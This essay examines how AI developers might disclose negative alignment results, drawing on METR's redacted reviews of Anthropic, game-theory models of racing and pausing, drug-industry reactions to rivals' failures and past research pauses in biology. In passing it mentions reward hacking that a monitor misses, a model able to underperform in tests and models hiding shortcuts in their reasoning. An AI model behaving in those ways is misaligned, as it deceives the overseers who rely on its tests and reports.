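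| Anthropic's rights | To veto the review or redact any part | To redact any information that was not already public |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had included in the internal version but withheld from the public one led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a negative alignment result that readers know only in outline.

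The November assessment went much deeper. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

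METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private report, as Brinsa (2026) does in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic had chosen the more reassuring of two accurate descriptions, and only someone with the private report could have noticed.

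Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. A committee of British MPs then asked about the redactions. Anthropic's UK and Ireland head Pip White replied on 4 December 2026 that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

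METR could publish all of its October review, for which it saw little, but had to leave most of the best evidence out of its November review, for which it saw a great deal. This pattern is probably general, because a company will show its most sensitive files only to someone who agrees not to publish them.

Readers of the November report must therefore trust METR's judgement. It helps that METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But it says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read the same files differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is hinting that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the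 public evidence. He accepts the redactions as necessary for getting any report, but suggests that Congress use its legal powers to demand the full version.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, objected to the whole arrangement in September, before the November report came out. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against settled standards. Cotra argues that AI safety has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. She therefore thinks talk of "verifying" is premature. If even experts have to rely on judgement, she wants the evidence to be public so that other experts can dispute it.

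Her argument is strongest for broad conclusions such as "the risk is low". It is weaker for a narrow negative result, because the company can state the claim precisely and an auditor can check one number. A good write-up therefore makes both the audit and the publication more useful.

### Details that help the wrong people

The details that let outsiders check a result can also make it dangerous to publish. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that data on how it trains models could help other developers go faster, which is an information hazard. The same data are also a trade secret. Either motive would lead to the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which one mattered more.

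Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that if publishing harms a company, for example by helping its competitors, the company will publish only news good enough to outweigh the harm. Companies with moderately good news then stay silent alongside those with bad news, so outsiders can no longer assume that silence means the worst. Similarly, when some details are hazardous to publish, a developer that merely wants to avoid embarrassment can cite the hazard as its reason for silence. An evaluator can make this much harder by confirming that the hidden details are hazardous, without revealing them.

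The details published with a failed safety method can be more dangerous than the method itself. A full report may describe the model, its training data and the computing power behind it, which rivals would like to know. Criminals would be more interested in the examples that got past a broken safeguard.

What a report discloses may also end up in the training data of future models, because developers train them on vast amounts of internet text, including research papers. If a paper prints the questions from a safety test, later models may be trained on them, and the test would stop working. Listing the kinds of misbehaviour a monitor misses could be worse, since later models could learn what goes undetected. Hu and colleagues at Anthropic studied a related effect in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). They trained models on invented documents that discussed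 reward hacking without demonstrating it, and the models became more or less likely to hack depending on what the documents claimed. Training similar to that used for Anthropic's products removed the most severe behaviour. The risk seems real but manageable, at least for the models of that time.

Researchers can reduce the risk of test questions ending up in training data by keeping the questions private. They can also add a "canary", a unique string of characters that lets developers find a document and leave it out of their training data, though this works only if developers look for the string.

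Often a developer can leave out the risky details without making the result harder to believe. For example, Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning. A rival that doubts Google's finding can apply the same penalty to a small model of its own and see whether the model stops mentioning its shortcuts. The rival needs the procedure and the measure, but no information about Gemini. When rivals can reproduce a failure on their own models, they do not have to trust the developer or an auditor. An audit matters more when the failure depends on one company's model or private records.

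### Four ways to release a result

A developer can choose how widely to share the details:

| Method | Who sees the details | Who can check the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone | Anyone with a suitable model | Attackers and later models can learn from the details |
| Staged release | Everyone, after a delay | At first nobody outside, then anyone | The developer may keep extending the delay |
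| Private sharing | Other developers | Other developers | Governments and the public have to take the companies' word for it |
| Auditor-only access | A few outside evaluators | Those evaluators | Everyone else has to trust the evaluators |

**Full publication** works well when a research tool fails. Google DeepMind tested its autoencoders on an open model, so anyone could repeat the work, and publishing the details put nobody in danger.

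**Staged release** has been used in both software and AI. Security researchers commonly tell a company about a flaw in private and publish the details after a fixed period, often 90 days. OpenAI published only a small version of its GPT-2 model in February 2019 because it feared misuse, and released the full version that November. A developer whose safeguard failed could announce the failure at once and hold back the examples that defeat it until it had a repair. It should still set a date in advance for publishing the examples, because some alignment failures may have no repair and the examples could otherwise stay private forever.

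Sharing failed results privately reaches the rivals who most need convincing, and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement already provides a channel for it. But Amodei expects some forms of coordination between companies to need government support for legal reasons, and officials are unlikely to support a slowdown based on evidence they haven't seen. If companies exchanged failed results privately and then slowed down together, they could also look like a cartel.

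**Auditor-only access** protects secrets best. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so with their permission it could run the same test on a safeguard at each company and, if both failed, announce that without telling either company how the other trains its models. Nobody seems to have tried this. Cotra's objection would still apply, because the public would have only METR's word. A second evaluator with access to the same files would help, particularly if the two wrote down their conclusions before comparing them.

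A developer can also use several of these methods for one result. For example, a developer whose monitor had stopped catching reward hacking could immediately publish the failure rate and the test procedure, so that rivals could run the same test on their own monitors. It could give an evaluator the transcripts to confirm the rate. It could wait 90 days to publish the examples the monitor missed, and keep the details of the model's training private permanently.

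## Working out whether rivals would slow down

A rival that believes a negative alignment result will decide whether to slow down based partly on what it expects other developers to do. Game theory, the mathematics of such choices, can show when bad news would change that decision.

### Two developers before the news

Suppose that two developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or to pause. The numbers are illustrative. The prize for building more powerful AI is worth 100. If both race, they get 50 each. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. If both pause, they get 45 each, because the delay costs them a little. A catastrophe would destroy the prize and cost each developer 100, whoever caused it. Both developers put the chance of one at 5 percent if both race, 4 percent if one does and 1 percent if neither does. Each developer's expected payoff is then

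(1 − chance of catastrophe) × share of the prize − chance of catastrophe × 100

If both race, for example, each has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 100 = 42.5. The table shows A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | B races | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| A races | 42.5 | 82.4 |
| A pauses | 5.6 | 43.55 |

A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 42.5, although they would have got 43.55 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios used for the position of the AI companies in the summer of 2026.

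In this example, each developer would gain only about one point by escaping the dilemma and pausing together, which is hardly enough to justify a negotiation.

### After the news

Now suppose both developers learn that a safety method they rely on doesn't work. They raise their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe to 50 percent if both race, 45 percent if only one does and 5 percent if neither does.

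| | B races | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| A races | −25 | 4.5 |
| A pauses | −39.5 | 37.75 |

A now prefers to pause if B pauses, but still prefers to race if B races, because pausing alone would give up most of A's share of the prize and cut the risk only from 50 to 45 percent. If both pause or both race, neither developer gains by changing course alone, so both outcomes are stable. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to hold back only if the others do.

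A's choice therefore depends on p, the probability it gives to B pausing. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compare the average payoffs of the two choices. With the numbers above, A should pause if

p × 37.75 + (1 − p) × (−39.5) > p × 4.5 + (1 − p) × (−25)

which works out at p > 14.5 / 47.75, or about 30 percent. Before the news, no value of p would have been high enough.

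All this assumes that both developers believe the result. If only A believes it, B still expects the payoffs in the first table and races. A can predict that, and it prefers −25 to −39.5, so it races too, even though it thinks the chance of a catastrophe is one in two. In this example, A gains nothing from being right unless it can convince B.

The news also has to be very bad to change the game. If it raised the three probabilities only to 15, 13 and 3 percent, a developer that raced alone would expect a payoff of 65.3, compared with 40.65 if both paused, so the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk with both pausing is 5 percent, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma only when the risk with one developer racing passes 27.5 percent. One failed experiment would rarely raise anyone's estimate that much.

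Weaker evidence can still help, because it makes an agreement more valuable. With the 15 percent figures, pausing together beats racing together by about 13 points instead of one. Both developers could then gain from a binding agreement, and a 25-point penalty for breaking it would be enough to make both comply.

An inspector's job would depend on how bad the news is. After very bad news, neither developer wants to race while the other pauses, so the inspector mainly has to reassure each that the other has stopped. After moderately bad news, each would like to cheat, so the inspector has to catch cheating and somebody has to punish it. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making promises to slow down verifiable. Without such checks, rivals have to judge from what they can see, which can be discouraging. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid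 slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic with Amodei's calls to slow down.

### Why the announcement should be public

Suppose A and B each discover the same failure in private tests. A thinks there is only a 25 percent chance that B has found it too. A developer that has not found it will race, so the chance that B pauses is at most 25 percent, which is below the threshold. A therefore races. B reasons the same way, and both end up with −25 although both know enough to prefer a pause.

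A private message from A to B would help but might not be enough. A could be 80 percent sure that B had read the message and taken it seriously. But if A thought that B still gave A only a 20 percent chance of pausing, A would expect B to race and would race too. Each developer has to consider what the other believes and what the other thinks the first believes.

Common knowledge removes these doubts. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A public announcement can create common knowledge because everyone who hears it can see that the others have heard it too. With private messages, each recipient has to guess who else was told and how they took it.

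Guessing whether rivals will pause gets harder with more developers. Suppose there are five, and if one races, the others will too. Each developer then has to estimate how likely it is that all four rivals will pause. If it thinks each has a 75 percent chance of pausing, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is about 32 percent, just over the threshold for pausing. If it thinks each has a 70 percent chance, the chance that all four pause falls to 24 percent, and it should race.

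An announcement makes it common knowledge that the result exists, but not that anybody believes it. For that, rivals would have to say publicly that they accept the result or, better, show it by slowing down. Askell and colleagues write that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation, and that misunderstandings about it may be especially damaging between countries with different languages and cultures.

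Publicizing a failure doesn't require revealing dangerous details. An evaluator such as METR could announce only that the same safeguard had failed at several companies. Each company would then learn that the others had the problem, and would know that its own failure was public too.

### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate. The table starts with the example as it stands after the bad news and changes one number at a time.

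| Condition | Possible change in the example | Confidence needed that the other will pause |
|---|---|---|
| High trust: each expects the other to cooperate | Each can see that the other has paused | 30 percent, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside: cooperating together pays well | Each gets 50 instead of 45 if both pause | 28 percent |
| Low exposure: cooperating alone costs little | A developer that pauses alone gets 20 instead of 10 | 21 percent |
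| Low advantage: exploiting the other's cooperation gains little | A developer that races alone gets 70 instead of 90 | 25 percent |
| Shared downside: both lose badly if neither cooperates | The risk if both race is 55 percent instead of 50 | 17 percent |

A negative alignment result mostly affects the last condition, but outsiders can change some of the others. When customers pay more for safe products, a developer loses less by pausing alone, and fines and lawsuits reduce what it gains by racing alone.

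If one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it in return, and distrust spreads in the same way. Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiveness because, without it, a misread signal could end the cooperation.

Askell and colleagues also think a single-round example like this one is too pessimistic. Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they can cooperate early to earn trust and punish a rival that takes advantage of them. But they note that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round. If AI is already speeding up its own development, as METR found at Anthropic, companies may have few rounds left to build trust.

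The example lets developers only race or pause, but real developers can also slow down partially. This option makes an agreement easier to start but harder to police, because a company that has cut its training by a fifth can claim that it is doing its part.

### When publishing a failure backfires

The example assumed that the failed method mattered equally to both developers. Suppose instead that A leads the race and the failure affects only A's safeguard, while B uses a different one and thinks its models are as safe as before. The chance of a catastrophe is 50 percent if both race and 45 percent if only A does, but still 4 percent if only B does and 1 percent if neither does. A now does better by pausing and B does better by racing, whatever the other does, so A gets 5.6 and B gets 82.4.

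The world is safer than if both had raced, because the developer that cannot control its models has stopped. But the developers have not slowed down together, and B has taken the lead. B may also be wrong about its own safeguard, and it would have little reason to check, because a bad result would spoil its chance to overtake. A leader that wants its rivals to slow down with it therefore has to show that their methods have the same fault. This is easier when the fault is in a widely used method, such as chain-of-thought monitoring, than when it is a mistake in one company's training.

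*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives another reason for care. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of precaution, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety), and its score is its skill minus that level. The team with the highest score wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its level of precaution. Each team also has a level of enmity towards the others, from 0 (it does not mind who wins) to 1 (it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster).

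The model compares teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, with teams that know their own skill and teams that know everyone's. If skill varies evenly from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
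| 5 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |

Disaster is least likely when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut precautions to make up for it, and when everyone's skill is public, a leader with a close rival has a reason to cut them too. Still, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own. For example, with two teams, enmity of 0.5 and skill that varies only from 0 to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent if teams know only their own skill and 67 percent if they know everyone's.

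However, the teams in this model learn only about skill, and they already know how much danger they run by cutting precautions. They never discover that their precautions work less well than they had thought, as developers would from a negative alignment result. The model is therefore weak evidence against publishing failures, but better evidence against publishing the capabilities of the AI models that failed. OpenAI's disclosure about Astra's ability to underperform in tests revealed both a failure and a capability.

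The model also leaves out agreements to pause together. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could use such agreements to escape a race to the bottom, but admit that secrecy about teams' skill can damage the trust the agreements would need.

### Rivals that are catching up

When everyone's skill is public in the model, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.25 ahead takes a quarter of full precautions if enmity is 1, and half if enmity is 0.5. The leader takes more precautions if it is further ahead or would mind losing less.

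Amodei makes much the same argument about countries. In a passage quoted by Berkowitz, he writes that democracies can slow down only as far as the American lead over authoritarian countries, mainly China, allows. If American companies slowed by more than that, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. According to the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), he also wants tighter limits on advanced chips, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and distillation (training a model on another's outputs). These limits would stop China from closing the gap while American companies slowed down.

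America's lead over China looks short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) put the best downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Both estimates cover only released models, so they miss any that companies in either country have not released. The lead looks more comfortable in computing power, which Anthropic calls the most important ingredient of frontier AI. Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in it, and *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the American advantage at about ten to one.

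A lead of a few months would allow only a short delay. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers kept their present pace, a three-month lead would disappear in six months and a seven-month lead in fourteen. A smaller slowdown would make the lead last longer, but the total delay when it ran out would still be three or seven months. Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, his limit rules out a delay that long unless the lead grows or China slows down too.

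One reply is that China might slow down anyway. *America First*, an essay on Substack, argues that slowing the American companies would probably slow foreign open models as well, if the researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimates of what drives those models' progress are about right. If Chinese progress fell to 80 percent of its present pace while American progress fell to half, a three-month American lead would last ten months, and American progress would be delayed by five months over that time. The essay describes this as speculation. It also suggests that American companies could delay their public releases without slowing their internal progress as much. That would protect the lead, but it would do little about accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a company's internal testing.

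The Astral Codex Ten article replies that safety rules would slow development very little. It estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would change the race with China by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, which is small compared with a tenfold advantage in computing power. That is a good answer to people who oppose safety testing because of China, but it does not apply to a slowdown large enough to give researchers an extra year. The article also points out that most advocates of a full pause want it to bind both countries. The campaign group Pause AI, for example, asks for an enforced treaty that China would sign.

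Other critics question how bad a Chinese lead would be. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. In the race model's terms, he thinks Amodei has set enmity too high. If he is right, American companies could be more cautious with the same lead. Amodei could answer that even a short lead might matter if AI speeds up its own development, though that would also raise the risk of losing control.

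Some people who describe AI as a race with China stand to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper ad telling President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Wang's interests are a reason to ask for better evidence, though they do not show that the argument is wrong. The argument has reached Washington. 观察者网 reports that on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump opposed slowing down and said that whoever wins AI wins.

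Any joint slowdown would need China's agreement. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should use the threat of throttling China's progress to get a deal that slows both sides. Amodei, by contrast, thinks a slowdown should protect the American lead, at least in the near term.

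The two-developer example suggests that the strength of the evidence affects how unequal a deal China would accept. Suppose a joint pause gave the leader 70 and the trailing side 20, instead of 45 each, with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. The trailing side would expect 14 from the pause. If it thought racing alone carried a 45 percent risk of catastrophe, it would expect only 4.5 from racing and would accept the pause. If it thought the risk was 35 percent, it would expect 23.5 from racing and would refuse, although it would still accept an equal pause, from which it would expect 37.75.

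Chinese developers and officials would have to believe the evidence before they slowed down, and American companies' warnings about their own products may not persuade them. Amodei welcomed White House steps in September to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could carry news of a failure quickly, but it would be private to the two governments, so companies in either country would not see what their rivals had learned.

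## How rivals in other fields reacted to published failures

Game theory can show when a company should slow down after a rival's bad news, but not whether companies do. The best evidence on that comes from the drug industry, where companies often test similar drugs at the same time and usually announce when they abandon one. Biologists have also paused research together several times, although they were reacting to a dangerous discovery or prospect rather than a failed safety method.

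### Dropping a drug after a rival's failure

When a competitor's drug fails, a drug company has a reason to continue developing its own because it faces less competition. But if the two drugs work in the same way, its own will probably fail too, so it also has a reason to stop.

In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) measured which reason has the stronger effect, using 10,639 projects that were in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Each project was one drug for one disease, and phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Krieger compared how often companies dropped a project in the six months after a rival's failure with how often they dropped projects of the same age, for the same disease, when there had been no such news. Krieger counted two drugs as the same technology if they acted on the same target in the body in the same way.

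| The rival's failed drug | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | Up 109 percent |
| Different disease, same technology | Up 17 percent |
| Same disease, different technology | No clear change |

Companies therefore responded mainly to what the failure told them about their own drug. Losing a competitor made little difference on average.

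The 109 percent increase is from a low base. Companies dropped an average of 1.2 percent of their phase II projects each quarter. At that rate, they would drop about 2.4 percent in six months without any news, and about 5 percent after the most relevant kind of failure. Krieger estimates that if companies had learned nothing from each other's failures, they would have ended 129 fewer of the 2,550 projects, or about 5 percent of the total.

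Two similar drugs might also fail at about the same time for the same reason, without either company reacting to the other. Krieger tested this by looking only at young projects, which were unlikely to have their own results yet, and found effects of about the same size. Companies also showed no sign of dropping more projects just before a rival's announcement. The estimate is fairly convincing, given that nobody can run an experiment on the companies.

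Some of the study's more detailed results give less reason to hope that a published failure will slow a race. In markets with few competitors, companies became more likely to continue their own projects when a rival using a different technology failed. There are only about five frontier AI developers, so a failure that affected one company's safeguard alone might encourage the others. Companies with drugs in phase III, the last stage before approval, did not react to phase II failures at all. A leading AI company might similarly dismiss a failure at a company behind it.

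Some companies say openly that they stopped trials because a rival's drug failed. In 2018 Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacodastat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug and gave Incyte's failure as a reason, and Bristol-Myers ended three trials of its own version, citing "emerging data" on the drugs' shared target.

### Waiting for somebody else's results

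Laws that force companies to publish can change what rivals do even before any results come out. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues studied a 2017 rule that tightened US requirements for reporting trial results. Before the rule, companies reported 60 percent of unsuccessful phase II trials within two years. After it, they reported 75 percent. The share for successful trials rose only from 85 to 92 percent, so the rule mostly increased the reporting of failures.

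Companies then slowed down. The median phase II trial took about 700 days before the rule and about 900 after it. The share of phase I trials that led to another trial within a year fell from nearly 70 percent to less than 50 percent. Cancer trials that had been running for two years had about eight active sites on average before the rule and fewer than four afterwards.

The explanation that Cunningham and colleagues favour is that companies were waiting to learn from each other. In their model, two companies each have a drug that works with probability p. With probability ρ the two drugs share the same fate, and otherwise their results are independent. If a rival's drug fails, the chance that a company's own drug works drops to

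P(works | rival's failed) = (1 − ρ) × p

Suppose two companies' projects each have a 30 percent chance of success. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, one company's failure lowers the other's chance only to 27 percent, so neither gains much by waiting for the other's result. If the correlation is 0.8, the chance drops to 6 percent, and each company would much rather the other went first. The more certain a company is that its rival will have to publish, the more it gains by waiting.

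Most of these figures compare trials before and after 2017, so rising costs or some other change could explain part of the slowdown. The strongest evidence that companies were waiting for results is that they were less likely to start a phase II trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported, a pattern that appeared only after the rule came in.

Capkun, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Do firms respond to peer disclosures?*, found that companies were more likely to abandon a trial when more of their peers had published closely related results. Competition can also make companies more secretive. According to *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, a company became 13 percent less likely to report its own trial results after a competitor's drug won approval.

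A publication rule seems to have slowed the whole drug industry without any agreement to pause, but a similar rule might not slow AI development. A drug can't be sold until it has been through safety trials, so a company that delays a trial also delays its product, whereas an AI developer can delay a safety experiment and keep training its model. If developers knew that rivals had to publish their failed safety research, some might do less of their own and wait for the results. AI development would then continue at the same speed with less safety work. Requiring each developer to run certain tests before releasing a model would prevent this.

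### The Alzheimer's drugs that failed one after another

BACE inhibitors are drugs that block an enzyme involved in making amyloid beta, the protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Several large companies were testing these drugs in 2017. All of them had stopped by the end of 2019, but their own explanations suggest that they mostly weren't reacting to one another's failures.

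BioCentury's *Merck's verubecestat reduces beta amyloid levels but fails to improve cognition, function* (2018) describes a trial in 1,958 patients in which the drug lowered amyloid as intended but did not improve patients' thinking or functioning. Merck stopped the trial in February 2017, after an outside committee saw "virtually no chance of finding a positive clinical effect".

Merck's failure involved the same disease and the same technology that the other companies were working on, and this kind of news had the largest effect in Krieger's data. Nine months later, Novartis and Amgen announced an additional trial of their own BACE inhibitor, umibecestat, in about 3,300 people. *Generation 2 targets cognitively normal ApoE4 carriers*, in The Hospitalist, gives the investigators' reasons for continuing. Merck had treated people who already had dementia, whereas the new trial would treat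 healthy people at high genetic risk, before plaques had done their damage. Merck's drug also blocked a second enzyme, BACE2, which might explain its side effects, and umibecestat was not supposed to block it. One investigator said that Merck's results had made him even more convinced that BACE inhibitors should be used early.

These were reasonable arguments, though they came from people with financial ties to drug companies. The programmes then ended as follows:

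| Drug | Companies | Stopped | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verubecestat | Merck | February 2017; second trial in early 2018 | Outside monitors thought a benefit unlikely |
| Atabecestat | Janssen | May 2018 | Raised liver enzymes |
| Lanabecestat | Lilly, AstraZeneca | June 2018 | An interim analysis predicted that the trial would miss its goal |
| Umibecestat | Novartis, Amgen | July 2019 | Patients' thinking got worse on some measures |
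| Elenbecestat | Eisai, Biogen | September 2019 | A safety review found that the risks outweighed the benefits |

Every company in the table cited results from its own patients. In one atabecestat study, 12 of the 104 people who took the drug had a liver enzyme level more than three times the normal limit, according to *Long-term safety and tolerability of atabecestat (JNJ-54861911), an oral BACE1 inhibitor*. Novartis (2019) stopped after a scheduled review of its own unblinded data.

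Rivals' results may still have affected how companies read their own. The most likely case is elenbecestat, a drug from Eisai and Biogen. Alzforum's *BACE Inhibitors* (2019) reported that the drug's safety board reviewed the data in spring 2019 and recommended continuing. Novartis stopped testing a rival drug in July, and Eisai and Biogen stopped in September after the board raised concerns. The board could have found something new, or it could have taken the same signs more seriously because of Novartis's news. By then, according to Endpoints News' *It's finally over*, analysts and investors had been calling on Eisai and Biogen to drop the drug for months.

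Eisai and Novartis had both defended their drugs as more selective than the failed ones. Eisai had calculated that its drug's selectivity ratio for BACE1 over BACE2 was about 3.5, compared with 2 for lanabecestat and 0.17 for verubecestat, both competitors' drugs. Eisai's drug was more selective, but this did not protect it. By December 2019 Lilly's John Sims said "We don't think it is a BACE1 versus BACE2 issue", and most researchers thought the whole class of drugs caused the harm, according to Alzforum's *Picking Through the Rubble, Field Tries to Salvage BACE Inhibitors*.

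Even then, one drug's failure did not perfectly predict another's. A later full analysis of the elenbecestat trials, described in Alzforum's *Drop of Hope?*, found no lasting decline in patients' thinking, and nobody knows why that drug was different. If Eisai had stopped in 2017 because of Merck's result, it would have saved a great deal of money and spared its patients some risk, but nobody would have learned of this difference.

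AI developers can make the same kind of argument as Novartis did, because a company that hears of a rival's failed monitor can nearly always find some difference in its own model or training. Sometimes the difference will matter. The company would be more believable if it said in advance which test result would show that the difference didn't matter, and then ran the test. Novartis took about two and a half years from Merck's first failure to learn whether its difference mattered, and an AI company might release several models in that time.

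The drug companies eventually cooperated, but by then none of them had a BACE trial left to protect. At a conference in December 2019, they compared data from the halted trials, and Maria Carrillo of the Alzheimer's Association called the degree of collaboration "unprecedented".

### Recombinant DNA

At a conference in June 1973, the biochemist Herbert Boyer described a method he had developed with Stanley Cohen for putting new genes into bacteria using recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. Some of the audience worried that the method could create dangerous microbes, and the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences on their behalf.

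In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that used bacteria to copy DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. Other experiments continued. Boyer and Cohen, who invented the method, were among the eleven people who signed, so they were asking for limits on their own work.

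The letter had no legal force, but there is no well-known case of anyone ignoring it. The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead under precautions matched to the estimated risk, while a few of the most dangerous would stay off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

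Scientists had little money to lose by pausing in 1974. Stanford University applied for a patent on the method during the pause, but Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first big company in the field, until 1976. Discipline seems to have been harder to keep once there was more to gain. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the gene for insulin used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet approved for the purpose.

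### The bird flu pause

In late 2011, news broke that two laboratories had made the H5N1 bird flu virus, or a hybrid containing part of it, spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the one in Wisconsin. The US government's biosecurity advisers recommended that journals omit the details needed to repeat the work.

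On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop experiments of this kind for 60 days, to give governments and scientists time to discuss them. The discussion took much longer, so the pause lasted about a year. Meanwhile the advisers changed their minds about the revised papers, and both appeared in full by June 2012. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over in countries that had decided on rules for the work. They asked scientists elsewhere, including in the United States, to wait until their governments had done the same.

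Nobody enforced this pause either, though the researchers depended on public funders who could have cut them off. The US government later used that power in October 2014, when it stopped new funding for experiments that could make flu and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. That freeze lasted until December 2017, about three times as long as the voluntary pause.

The 60-day limit probably made the voluntary pause easier to join. But the announcement listed no conditions for resuming work, so there was nothing to check when the 60 days ended.

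### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could control it. They published their evidence in a 299-page technical report. Nobody had made a mirror bacterium, and the group thought it was at least a decade away.

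"Confronting risks of mirror life", a 2024 paper in Science, recommended that nobody try to create mirror life, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. Research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines, could continue. Some co-authors gave up their own plans, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell.

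The warning was a recommendation without legal force or an end date. At meetings in 2025, scientists discussed where the prohibited work should begin, including whether anyone should build a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that cells use to make proteins. The case is encouraging because researchers stopped well before the danger existed. But stopping was also unusually easy, because they gave up something that they could not yet do and that nobody was selling.

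### How AI compares

| Case | Actors | Money at stake | Did one party's bad news apply to the others? | Could others see who had stopped? | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE inhibitors | Eight companies with five main drugs | Very large if a drug worked, almost none if it failed | Mostly, though side effects varied | Yes, companies announced it | None agreed; some researchers want to try lower doses |
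| Recombinant DNA | A small but growing number of laboratories | Little at the time | Yes, for anyone doing the same experiments | Partly, through publications and colleagues | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them |
| H5N1 | A few laboratories; 39 people signed | Grants and careers | Yes, for anyone doing the same experiments | Partly, through funders and publications | At first only a date, later national rules |
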